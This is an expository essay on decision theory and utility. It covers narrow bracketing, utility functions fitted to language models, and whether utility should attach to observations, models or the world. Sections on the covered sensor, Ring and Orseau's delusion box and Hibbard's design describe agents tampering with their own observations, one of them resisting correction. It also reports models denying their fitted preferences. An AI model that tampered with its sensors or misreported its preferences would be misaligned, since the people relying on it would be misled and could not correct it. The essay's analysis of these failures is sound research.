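| Combination | 25 per cent chance | 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

B and C together are the same as A and D plus a certain $10. Nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose A and D, yet 73 per cent of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose them when the stakes were large and imaginary, and 60 per cent did when the stakes were small and real. Thoma and Weisberg worried about gambles that leave out the luck in the rest of a person's life, but here the gamble left out of each choice is the other one on the same page.

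The economists Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, worked out which attitudes to risk make people vulnerable. Their theorem uses the certainty equivalent of a lottery, which is the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as playing it. Her risk premium is the amount she would give up on average to avoid the risk:

risk premium = average prize − certainty equivalent

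Suppose a person brackets narrowly, can rank all lotteries, always prefers more money and has a certainty equivalent for every lottery. If adding the same sum to every prize in some lottery changes her risk premium by more than d, then there is a pair of independent choices in which she will pick a combination that is worse, by d for certain, than another she could have picked.

To see why, take a lottery with an average prize of m, and let her premium be p. Add s to every prize and let the new premium be q, with q smaller than p. She will accept a sure sum just above m − p instead of the original lottery, and she will turn down a sure sum just below m + s − q to play the improved one. Offered both choices, she ends up with about m − p plus the improved lottery. If she reversed both choices, she would have about m + s − q plus the original lottery. The improved lottery is just the original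 with s added, so both combinations carry the same risk, and the reversed one pays more by

(m + s − q) − (m − p) − s = p − q

For example, take a woman who values any sum of money at its square root. An even chance of $0 or $100 is worth $25 to her, so her risk premium is $25. An even chance of $300 or $400 is worth about $348 to her, so her risk premium is under $2. She will take a sure $26 over the smaller lottery and turn down a sure $347 to play the larger one. Together, these choices leave her with $326 or $426, while the opposite choices would have left her with $347 or $447. She never takes a gamble for its own sake, and none of the options involves a loss. She chooses this way because risk worries her less when the sums are larger.

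Someone escapes the trap only if her premium for a lottery stays the same however much we add to its prizes. Among people who maximise expected utility, this is true of those whose utility is linear in money, and of those with constant absolute risk aversion, whose utility for a sum x has the form

U(x) = a − b × e^(−rx)

with b and r positive for someone who dislikes risk. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that economists widely agree that this is not the family that fits people best. They also prove that partial narrow bracketing is enough. If someone gives almost all the weight to her total winnings and only a little to each gamble by itself, some pair of choices will still catch her, unless her utility has this special form. How often people meet such pairs outside a laboratory is a separate question, which the theorem doesn't settle.

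Their experiments repeated the original problem with 190 people in a London laboratory and in a survey of American households. The laboratory stakes were either a few pounds or a hundred times as much. In some versions, people chose one of the four combinations from a list that showed the totals.

| Version | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, small real stakes | 53 | 28% |
| Laboratory, small imaginary stakes | 44 | 34% |
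| Laboratory, large imaginary stakes | 48 | 54% |
| Laboratory, small real stakes, totals shown | 45 | 0% |
| Survey, large imaginary stakes | 88 | 66% |
| Survey, large imaginary stakes, totals shown | 86 | 6% |

Few people chose A and D when shown the totals, so those who chose them without the totals were not doing so because they liked the combination. Paying people made no significant difference at small stakes. The highest figures all come from large imaginary stakes, and Holt and Laury's results suggest that people might choose differently with hundreds of real pounds. In another of the survey's problems, 29 per cent chose the worse combination even when shown the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain why. They estimate that people make about 89 per cent of such decisions with narrow brackets, but this assumes that everyone has the same utility function.

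### Utility functions fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the method of choices between descriptions to language models. They wrote 500 one-line outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times in each order, because the answers vary from one run to the next. The main tests covered 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The newest models date from around the end of 2024.

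To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the gap between the averages, measured against the noise, into a probability. A gap equal to the noise gives 84 per cent, and no gap gives 50 per cent. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit some of the answers, and the researchers then check whether these numbers predict the rest.

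The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle like the fruit trader's. Larger models also valued a lottery closer to the average of its prizes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found similar results when it fitted utilities to seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94 per cent of the remaining answers, and at least 88 per cent for each model.

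The best-known results of Mazeika and colleagues are exchange rates between lives. They fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good X, such as N lives in a given country:

U(N units of X) = a × ln N + b

with a and b estimated separately for each good. From the curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for that of one atheist. They add that the same model may deny such a preference when someone asks about it directly.

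The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small errors. If two curves have the same slope a, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a vertical gap of only 2.3 × a, and an error of 0.7 × a in that gap doubles or halves the rate. The short descriptions could also prompt different guesses about different countries, such as how poor the people are or how they came to be in danger, and the rate would then partly reflect those guesses.

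### Wording, order and cycles

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages about software. The utilities from the different versions were closely correlated.

Changes that suggest a different purpose have much larger effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) had models choose whether to buy a premium product, with cues that presented the purchase as either pleasurable or practical. With the pleasurable cues, the average model chose the premium product more than twice as often. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248 per cent, and paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36 per cent. The treat result is not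 clearly an inconsistency, since a treat is arguably a different outcome from a routine purchase. The same argument is harder to make for the gift card, unless the buyer can use it for fewer things than cash.

The order of the options also affects the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and the utilities then predict other choices better. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), which tested Claude models among others, warns that an even split is ambiguous, because it can come from a model that weighs the two options and finds them equal or from one that always picks the same position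 regardless of the options.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for inconsistencies that neither order nor wording could explain. They tested DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B on four sets of 50 items. The models chose which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. They were given each pair in both orders and in four wordings.

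If every item has one utility and the noise is the same for all of them, a model that picks, say, x over y 70 per cent of the time and y over z 80 per cent of the time should pick x over z at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this condition far more often than chance would explain, even with the order and wording held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

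Some violations are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' formula, because it lets the noise differ between outcomes, and unequal noise can break the condition without any cycle. But a stable cycle like the one with the athlete doesn't fit the formula. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and switch between them from answer to answer, much as Bales's board of directors has circular preferences although each director is consistent. This explanation often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did, though they acknowledge that cycles may have other sources.

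These results are compatible with the high accuracy of the fitted utilities. The 500 outcomes include many pairs that almost any ranking would get right, such as an asteroid impact and a gift of $10. Fifty jokes or fifty road victims are much more alike, so a model can more easily choose inconsistently among them. There is good evidence that the larger models choose consistently between widely different outcomes, provided researchers average over the order of the options. A single utility function is a much less reliable summary when the outcomes are similar or when their descriptions suggest different purposes.

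### From answers to conduct

These answers may not predict what a model will do. Mazeika and colleagues went some way towards testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. These answers were still about imaginary situations, so they don't show what a model would do when faced with a real choice.

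Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in detailed scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers are permitted. Letting models give a neutral answer to the general questions filtered out weak preferences, and the remaining ones correlated much more strongly with the models' forced choices in scenarios. When models could also give a neutral answer in the scenarios, many kept answering "depends", and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

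Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model in a scenario about a runaway trolley isn't really facing a choice. In their experiments, 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they picked. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices. These results are evidence of stable patterns in what models choose to work on, but the experiments didn't test whether answers about kayaks and asteroids predict those patterns.

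For a more direct comparison, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used those preferences to predict choices in the final round of several games, where planning ahead no longer matters. The predictions and the actual results differed most consistently in how much money the model won for itself. Differences in the partner's winnings and in effects on the environment depended on the game and the model.

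Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's fitted utilities affect the quality of its work. They gave their seven models writing and translation tasks, framed as competitions in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models then judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

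The models did have room to improve, since a plain instruction to try harder produced the winning entry 77 per cent of the time. What the sponsor would fund also made a difference. When the prize was something harmful, the models' entries won only about 40 per cent of the time against entries written with no sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so the models may have been responding to alarming text rather than to a consequence. The experiment also shares the weakness of Holt and Laury's imaginary prizes, because no sponsor existed and a model may have had no reason to think its essay would save anyone.

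A study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman describe, found that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. So fitted utilities may predict a model's conduct when it recommends or declines something, which is close to answering another question about preferences. They have not predicted how hard a model works, and they predict its winnings in games poorly. None of these experiments tests whether GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person if it were allocating ambulances. To find out, researchers would have to compare its exchange rates with decisions it had reason to treat as real.

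## Utility over observations, over the model and over the world

In those experiments, a written description took the place of an event. An agent acting in the world faces a related problem, because it learns about outcomes only through its observations, which it uses to build a world model. In the commuter's table, "dry" could refer to a sensor reading, the agent's belief that she is dry, or the actual state of her clothes. These usually agree, and then one label for all three is enough to make a good choice. They can differ when an act changes one of them without changing the others.

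### The covered sensor

Suppose a robot walks to work with the commuter and receives readings from a moisture sensor in her coat. The robot can hold an umbrella over her, do nothing, or put tape over the sensor so that it reads "dry" in any weather. As before, the chance of rain is 0.3, being dry is worth 10, being wet is worth 0, and carrying the umbrella lowers utility by 2. Taping the sensor lowers utility by 1.

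The domain of a utility function is the set of things it assigns numbers to. An observation-based function would assign the 10 to the reading "dry", while a world-based function would assign it to the commuter being dry.

| | Score if readings matter | Score if her being dry matters |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Do nothing | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Cover the sensor | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 |

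A robot whose utility depends on the sensor's readings covers the sensor, and the commuter gets wet three days in ten, whereas it would carry the umbrella if its utility depended on her being dry.

She might not be able to tell from experience which kind of robot she has. When the chance of rain is below 0.1, doing nothing scores more than 9 in both columns, so either robot leaves the umbrella at home. If using the tape took 3 points off the score instead of 1, covering the sensor would always score less than carrying the umbrella, and the two robots would behave alike whatever the chance of rain. The sensor reading is a good stand-in for her being dry as long as the robot has no way to change it that loses fewer points than keeping her dry.

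Jeffrey's averaging rule gives a reading of "dry" a value of 10 when the robot carries the umbrella but only 7 when it has covered the sensor, because she is then dry seven times in ten. With 7 in that cell, covering the sensor scores 7 − 1 = 6, which is correct. The observation-based robot goes wrong because its utility function gives the reading the same value whatever the robot has done to the sensor.

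A model-based utility function assigns the 10 when the robot's model represents the commuter as dry. If the model includes the tape, it represents a covered sensor as giving no information. Her estimated chance of being dry stays at 0.7, so covering the sensor scores 6. But the model may be wrong, for example by representing a torn umbrella as intact.

A robot with a world-based function would make the same mistake, because it also has to predict the results of its acts from its model. The two functions lead to different acts only when the robot can tamper with the model. Suppose it could edit its memory so that it will believe she is dry, and that this would subtract 1 from its score. The edit scores 9 if the robot values what its model will contain afterwards, but 6 if it uses its present model to predict whether she will be dry. Either robot can be called "model-based", but only the second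 would help the commuter.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this kind of tampering in general. Their agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history of actions and observations, and gives simpler environments a higher probability. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for asking what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

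Ring and Orseau add a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. Each act has two parts, an ordinary act and a small program for the box. The program transforms each observation the environment produces, and the agent receives the result. At first the program changes nothing. The box formalizes wireheading, a term from experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through a wire.

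A reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation, will use the box. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r its average reward without the box. Using the box brings a reward of 1 at every step if the box exists, so it is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, since no reward can exceed 1. The first is larger once

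P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that averages 0.8 by honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is about 83 per cent sure that the box is there, and it can become as sure as it needs to be by exploring.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the box has probability P of producing suitable observations in one step, while actually reaching the goal takes four. Using the box then has an expected utility of P/2, and reaching the goal has a utility of 1/16, so the agent prefers the box when P is above 1/8. An agent that values correct predictions also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence that it can easily predict.

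The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which values observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the world outside the box from observations it programmed the box to produce, so Ring and Orseau argue that it will not use the box consistently. Its utility is also a function of its history, so defining utility over observations doesn't always lead to self-deception. It does when the agent can fabricate the observations it values more easily than it can earn them.

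Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of the arguments are proofs. They also consider environments that can alter an agent's program. In one simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. Such an agent still has a reason to care about the world, because the world can interfere with its rewards. A robot that had taped over the commuter's sensor would likewise have a reason to stop her from removing the tape.

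### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard looked for a remedy in how he thinks about his dogs. When he can't see or hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model of the dogs, which he formed from past observations. Because he cares about them, he would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were. A film on television also gives him false observations, but he uses them to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

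Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns this into a design for artificial agents. The agent begins with a training period, in which it explores and records a history h of its acts and observations. It then looks for the program q that best explains the history, by maximising

P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

where P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce those observations in response to those acts, and |q| is the program's length. The second factor favours short programs. The winner, q₀, is the agent's model of its environment.

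The designer can't write a utility function in terms of q₀, because q₀ doesn't exist until the agent has learned it. So the designer writes a specification, such as a verbal description or a set of pictures, and the agent searches the model for a structure that matches it. Once the agent has found a match, it calculates the utility of a history as

U(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

Here z is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model, and u(h, z) is the value of that sequence together with the history. In the commuter's case, the hidden state is whether she is dry, so the formula multiplies 10 by the probability that she is dry and subtracts the cost of the robot's act.

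Covering the sensor is unattractive because the history includes acts as well as observations. A history in which the sensor reads "dry" after the robot has covered it differs from one in which the uncovered sensor reads "dry". A function of the readings alone would have to treat the two histories as the same.

One of Hibbard's examples resembles a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then moves at random to one of two positions. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next position correctly. It sees the switch through a reading that it can overwrite. During training, it overwrites the reading for a step or two, stops, and finds that the reading returns to its old value. Something other than the reading must have stored that value, so the agent's model has to include both the switch and the reading. If the agent leaves the reading alone, it can predict three steps out of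 four with certainty and has an even chance on the fourth, averaging (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it always overwrites the reading, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it doesn't use its delusion box. In another example, the agent never observes the valued variable and has to infer it from two others. It again leaves its observations intact.

The general reason Hibbard suggests for this is that model-based agents need accurate estimates of the environment to maximise their utility. This is convincing for agents that score by guessing correctly, as in both of his examples. It is less convincing for the commuter's robot, because learning that she is wet doesn't make her dry unless the robot can respond, for example by opening the umbrella. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. The model-based robot still has no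 reason to spend anything on tape, but it might not spend anything on keeping the sensor working either.

An agent might instead try to replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that it won't if it discounts the future at a constant rate, its environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges any change by its current utility function, and by that standard a future in which it pursues something else is no improvement.

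The construction depends most heavily on the matching step. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching algorithm exists but doesn't describe one. In his examples, the specifications are phrases such as "the environment variable that is observed", and each matches exactly one variable. He acknowledges that a specification might match several things in a learned model, or nothing, in which case the agent fails or goes on searching. He also considers a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health in a model that nobody designed.

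Designers of a chess program can avoid this step because they know the whole environment in advance and can write the utility function directly in terms of it. Designers who knew nothing about the environment could not write a specification. Hibbard places the physical world between these cases and expects designers to know enough about it for the method to work. Even a good match does not protect against a bad model. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

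### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a delusion box for people, which he called the experience machine. It could give someone any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, unaware that she was there. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the experience of it.

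A person who valued only her experiences would plug in, if she trusted the machine. So would someone who valued what her future model of the world will contain, since in the tank she will believe that she is a novelist. Someone who based her choice on whether her present model predicts that she will write a novel would refuse. The machine is harder to resist than Hibbard's box because it erases the memory of plugging in. Hibbard's agents keep a complete history that they cannot alter, so they always know when they have tampered with their observations.

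But people might refuse for other reasons, such as fear of the tank or attachment to the life they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published an experiment that reversed the choice. He asked 72 students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine, and to choose whether to stay or go back to reality. Some read nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent of them chose to leave. Others read that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and only 13 per cent of them chose to leave. A third group read that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 50 per cent of them chose to leave.

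If people refused the machine only because they valued reality, most students who knew nothing else about their real lives should have chosen to leave it. Only about half did, and the share was no higher among those offered a life of wealth in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that much of the reluctance to plug in comes from a preference for the way things already are. The prison version is less informative, because someone can value reality highly and still value staying out of prison more.

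The results don't show that people value only experience. Half the students were willing to give up a familiar life for a real one, and some of those who chose to stay may have felt committed to the people they knew, even after reading that the machine had produced them. The groups were small and the choice was purely hypothetical, so we should be cautious about the exact percentages. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill that produces similar experiences and found that more people would take the pill, which suggests that part of the resistance is to the tank and the wires. Refusing the machine is therefore weaker evidence for a world-based utility function than Nozick supposed, though few people's answers fit a purely observation-based one.

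### The pointers problem

Even if a person cares about the world and not about her observations, someone who wants to help her still needs to know which things in the world she cares about. The AI researcher John Wentworth discusses this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), starting from the point that people mostly value latent variables, which are things in their world models that they infer and do not directly observe. Someone who cares whether a friend is happy sees a smile and infers the happiness. She may also care about people she will never meet and things she could never check. Wentworth gives the example of paying to have one's name engraved on a plaque that will leave the solar system on a spacecraft. The customer wants her name to be on the plaque, but she might never find out if it was left off.

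A person can value such things without calculating how good the whole world is. Suppose her utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each thing she cares about:

U = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + …

If her choice affects only X₃, she needs to compare only the values of f₃, because the other terms are the same whatever she does. An observer therefore can't learn from her choices how much she values the things those choices don't affect.

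She wants her friend to be happy, and it isn't enough for her to believe that he is, so her utility seems to depend on the actual world. This is hard to reconcile with another plausible claim, that her utility takes its inputs from her own model, which may include things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

Suppose a woman puts out a saucer of milk every night for the ghost in her house. In the morning the saucer is empty, and she is glad that the ghost is content. She buys a robot and asks it to keep the ghost happy. The robot's model contains no ghost, but it contains a neighbour's cat that comes in through the cellar window and drinks the milk. The robot could feed the cat, since the cat causes everything she attributes to the ghost. It could pour the milk down the sink each night, which would preserve her belief with less effort. It could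 also tell her about the cat and ask what she wants now. Her utility function doesn't determine which of these is best, because it takes the ghost's happiness as its input and nothing in the robot's model corresponds to that.

Wentworth states the general problem as finding which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do. He adds that we also need to say what "correspond" means here. Sometimes a correspondence clearly exists. An alien with a very different model could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tells it a lot about others. So "tree" probably has a counterpart in any model that predicts well, while "ghost" may not.

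Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an artificial agent that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds, one of which has a genocide in a distant country. If the pictures don't show the genocide, she ranks that world as high as the others. If she marks down only the worlds whose news reports show mass graves, the agent may conclude that she wants genocides kept out of the news. She could rank the agent's possible acts instead, but then she has to predict their consequences with her own model of the world, which may be worse than the agent's or lack the necessary concepts. The agent would repeat her model's mistakes if it relied on that model, but its own model may have no variable to which her values apply.

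### Names and opacity

Even when everyone agrees that an object exists, a person's attitudes toward it can depend on which name is used for it. In *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (2024), the philosopher Anna Mahtani makes this point about credences, or degrees of belief. She describes Tom, who is confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubts that Eric Blair is, because he doesn't know that they are the same man. She calls credence claims opaque, meaning that replacing one name with another for the same thing can turn a true claim into a false one. She argues that the states, outcomes and acts in a decision table are all opaque in this way.

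Estimates of welfare can also depend on how a person is named. *Names that contain multitudes* (2024) gives an example in which its author has promised her colleague Dr Brown to finish some marking by the morning, but is enjoying an online game of chess with a stranger called Nerdslayer. She expects Dr Brown to be better off if she does the marking and Nerdslayer to be better off if she plays on. She doesn't know that Dr Brown is Nerdslayer, so her estimate of what is best for him depends on which name she uses.

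A puzzle about two envelopes shows how a name can distort a whole decision table. You hold one of two envelopes, and you know only that one contains a cheque for twice as much as the other. Call the amount in your envelope M. If yours is the smaller cheque, switching brings 2M, and if it is the larger, switching brings M/2. The two cases are equally likely, so switching seems to be worth

0.5 × 2M + 0.5 × M/2 = 1.25M

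and keeping your envelope only M. But if you call the amount in the other envelope N, the same argument shows that you should keep yours.

Suppose the cheques are for 10 and 20 euros. M is 10 if you hold the smaller cheque and 20 if you hold the larger. Switching gets you 20 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it averages 15, the same as keeping your envelope. The formula is wrong because it uses M as a single amount, when M is a different amount in each state. Similarly, the value of the swimmer's voucher changed with the weather while its label stayed the same.

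Mahtani's remedy, from a book quoted in Fusco's *Diagonal decision theory* (2024), is to describe each outcome so that the agent expects it to have the same value in every state. This allows "20 euros" but rules out "M". Fusco worries that such a rule is too restrictive, since it could exclude an ordinary word like "today" for someone who doesn't know what day it is. She would keep the description and ask, for each state, what it would refer to if that state were actual. If the smaller cheque is for x, then M refers to x in one state and 2x in the other, and both acts score 1.5x.

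Hibbard's specifications are also descriptions, so their wording matters. Suppose the robot's specification is "the person in the blue coat", and one morning the commuter lends her coat to a colleague. Even with a perfect model and an uncovered sensor, the robot will hold the umbrella over the colleague. If the specification were "the owner of the blue coat", the robot would stay with the commuter. Both descriptions fit the same woman on every earlier morning, so the designer had no need to choose between them.

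### Complete worlds and events

One way to avoid ambiguous labels would be to define utility over complete physical descriptions of the world. The AI researcher Abram Demski argues against this view, which he calls reductive utility, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). In this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function assigns a number to each world. The function is also computable, meaning that a single program can take the description of any world and calculate its utility to any desired accuracy in finite time.

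On this view, a utility function for the commuter's robot would have to take the position of every particle as input and compute whether the arrangement includes a dry commuter. If someone values beauty, her utility function has to include a way to detect beauty in the physics. Demski prefers to start from what an agent can think about. He uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, which assigns utilities to events, or propositions, such as "the commuter is dry", without needing complete worlds. The theory can include tables and chairs on the same terms as quarks, since an agent infers all of them from experience.

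His main example concerns a button. Pressing it on any day brings a utility of 10, and never pressing it brings −10. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with 1 for the day of the press and 0 for every other day. A program that computes the utility reads the string from the beginning. If it finds a 1, it stops and outputs 10. If the string contains only zeros, the program never stops, because a 1 could still follow any number of zeros. No program can compute this utility function, so reductive utility excludes a preference that seems easy to understand.

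An agent that evaluates events needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it can update each day. (A later section discusses what it means for an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts.) Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second and so on. If it hasn't pressed by the end of day n, the probability that it ever will is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), and its expected utility is

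20 / (1 + 2ⁿ) − 10

This is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. Pressing the button gives 10, so the agent presses it at once, without having to evaluate an endless string.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replies in a review of Demski's essay that the event-based approach doesn't always make expected utility computable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program finishes after n steps. Anyone can simulate the machine day by day. But the probability that it ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually finishes, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute. The expected utility of the easily described event "the machine is running" is therefore uncomputable. Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions when computable ones still raise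 so many unsolved problems.

She agrees with Demski that an agent shouldn't have to state its values in terms of fundamental physics, but she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker's theory offers at most a hint of a solution. A complete account would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how new observations change their utilities, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves sensibly. This objection seems right, because calling "the commuter is dry" a proposition doesn't settle whether a damp sleeve counts or which woman is the commuter. Demski has since acknowledged that he set up a false dichotomy. He had wanted to argue separately that beliefs can apply to events, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utilities seem less strange on that view.

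Kosoy also argues that the problem of physical concepts gives no reason to abandon utility functions. She points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which an agent can be uncertain about which probabilities are correct, and which keeps a utility function, though she grants that it has drawbacks of its own. A review of Wentworth's essay sets out a related approach that is easier to describe. The agent's utility function applies to a coarse model, which leaves many details of how the world works open. Each detailed hypothesis the agent considers comes with a map ι that assigns every detailed state s to a state of the coarse model. The utility of a detailed state is then

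U(s) = r(ι(s))

where r is the utility function on the coarse states.

The robot's coarse model might contain only two states, "dry", worth 10, and "wet", worth 0. A detailed hypothesis could track the water in each layer of the commuter's clothing, with a map that assigns her to "wet" if the total is more than a spoonful. The robot can then learn more about fabrics and rain without changing either utility. Her utility function no longer has to be defined in terms of particles, and the robot can compute it from whatever model predicts best. But the coarse model stays fixed, so the approach works only if every hypothesis the robot comes to believe has states that can be mapped to "dry" or "wet". For example, the woman with the saucer of milk would need a map from states of a world of cats to states of a world of ghosts.

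## When the agent's concepts change

The robot's coarse model of "dry" and "wet" works only as long as the commuter needs no other labels. But people's concepts change in three ways. People add a possibility, as the commuter does if she has only thought about rain and dry weather and then reads about hail. They split one, as she does when she notices that some rainy days are windy. Sometimes they replace a whole vocabulary, as physicists did when they stopped treating heat as a fluid and started treating it as the motion of particles.

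Bayes' rule covers none of these changes. Under the rule, a person who learns a fact removes the possibilities it excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. This never adds a possibility to her list, and scaling can't raise a probability of zero.

### Keeping the old ratios

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that when the list grows, the old probabilities should keep their ratios to one another. Suppose the commuter gives hail a probability of 0.1. Rain and dry weather then share the remaining 0.9 in their old ratio of 3 to 7, so rain falls from 0.3 to 0.27 and dry weather from 0.7 to 0.63. If she later learned that it could not hail, she would apply Bayes' rule and divide both numbers by 0.9, which brings back 0.3 and 0.7. The proposal is called "reverse Bayesianism" because adding hail is the reverse of this update.

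The rule follows from Karni and Vierø's assumption that a discovery doesn't change a person's preference between two acts that have the same result in every new state. Before the commuter knew about hail, she was indifferent between a bet paying 7 euros if it rains and one paying 3 euros if it is dry, since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3. Neither bet pays anything if it hails, so under the assumption she must still be indifferent after she learns about hail. This is possible only if her probabilities for rain and dry weather are still in the ratio 3 to 7.

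Karni and Vierø construct states from acts and outcomes. A state specifies the outcome of every act, so two acts and two outcomes give four conceivable states. Discovering a third outcome adds five new states, for a total of nine. Discovering a third act instead raises the number from four to eight, because each old state splits in two according to which outcome the new act would bring. Each old state's probability is divided between its two parts, and the ratios between the old states' probabilities again stay the same.

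They also discuss people who know about an act and an outcome but think the act can't lead to the outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. When people discover such a link, the list of conceivable states stays the same, but a state that had zero probability now has a positive probability. The ratio rule still applies to the remaining states. *Reverse Bayesianism*, a later generalisation by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), also allows for a discovery that adds some states and rules out others.

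Karni and Vierø assume that when a person becomes aware of new possibilities, she still ranks lotteries over the old outcomes the same way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method derives utilities from that ranking, so the old utilities also stay the same if we keep the same zero and unit. The commuter keeps 10 for "dry, hands free", 8 for "dry, carrying" and 0 for "wet", and only has to assign utilities to the new outcomes that hail might cause.

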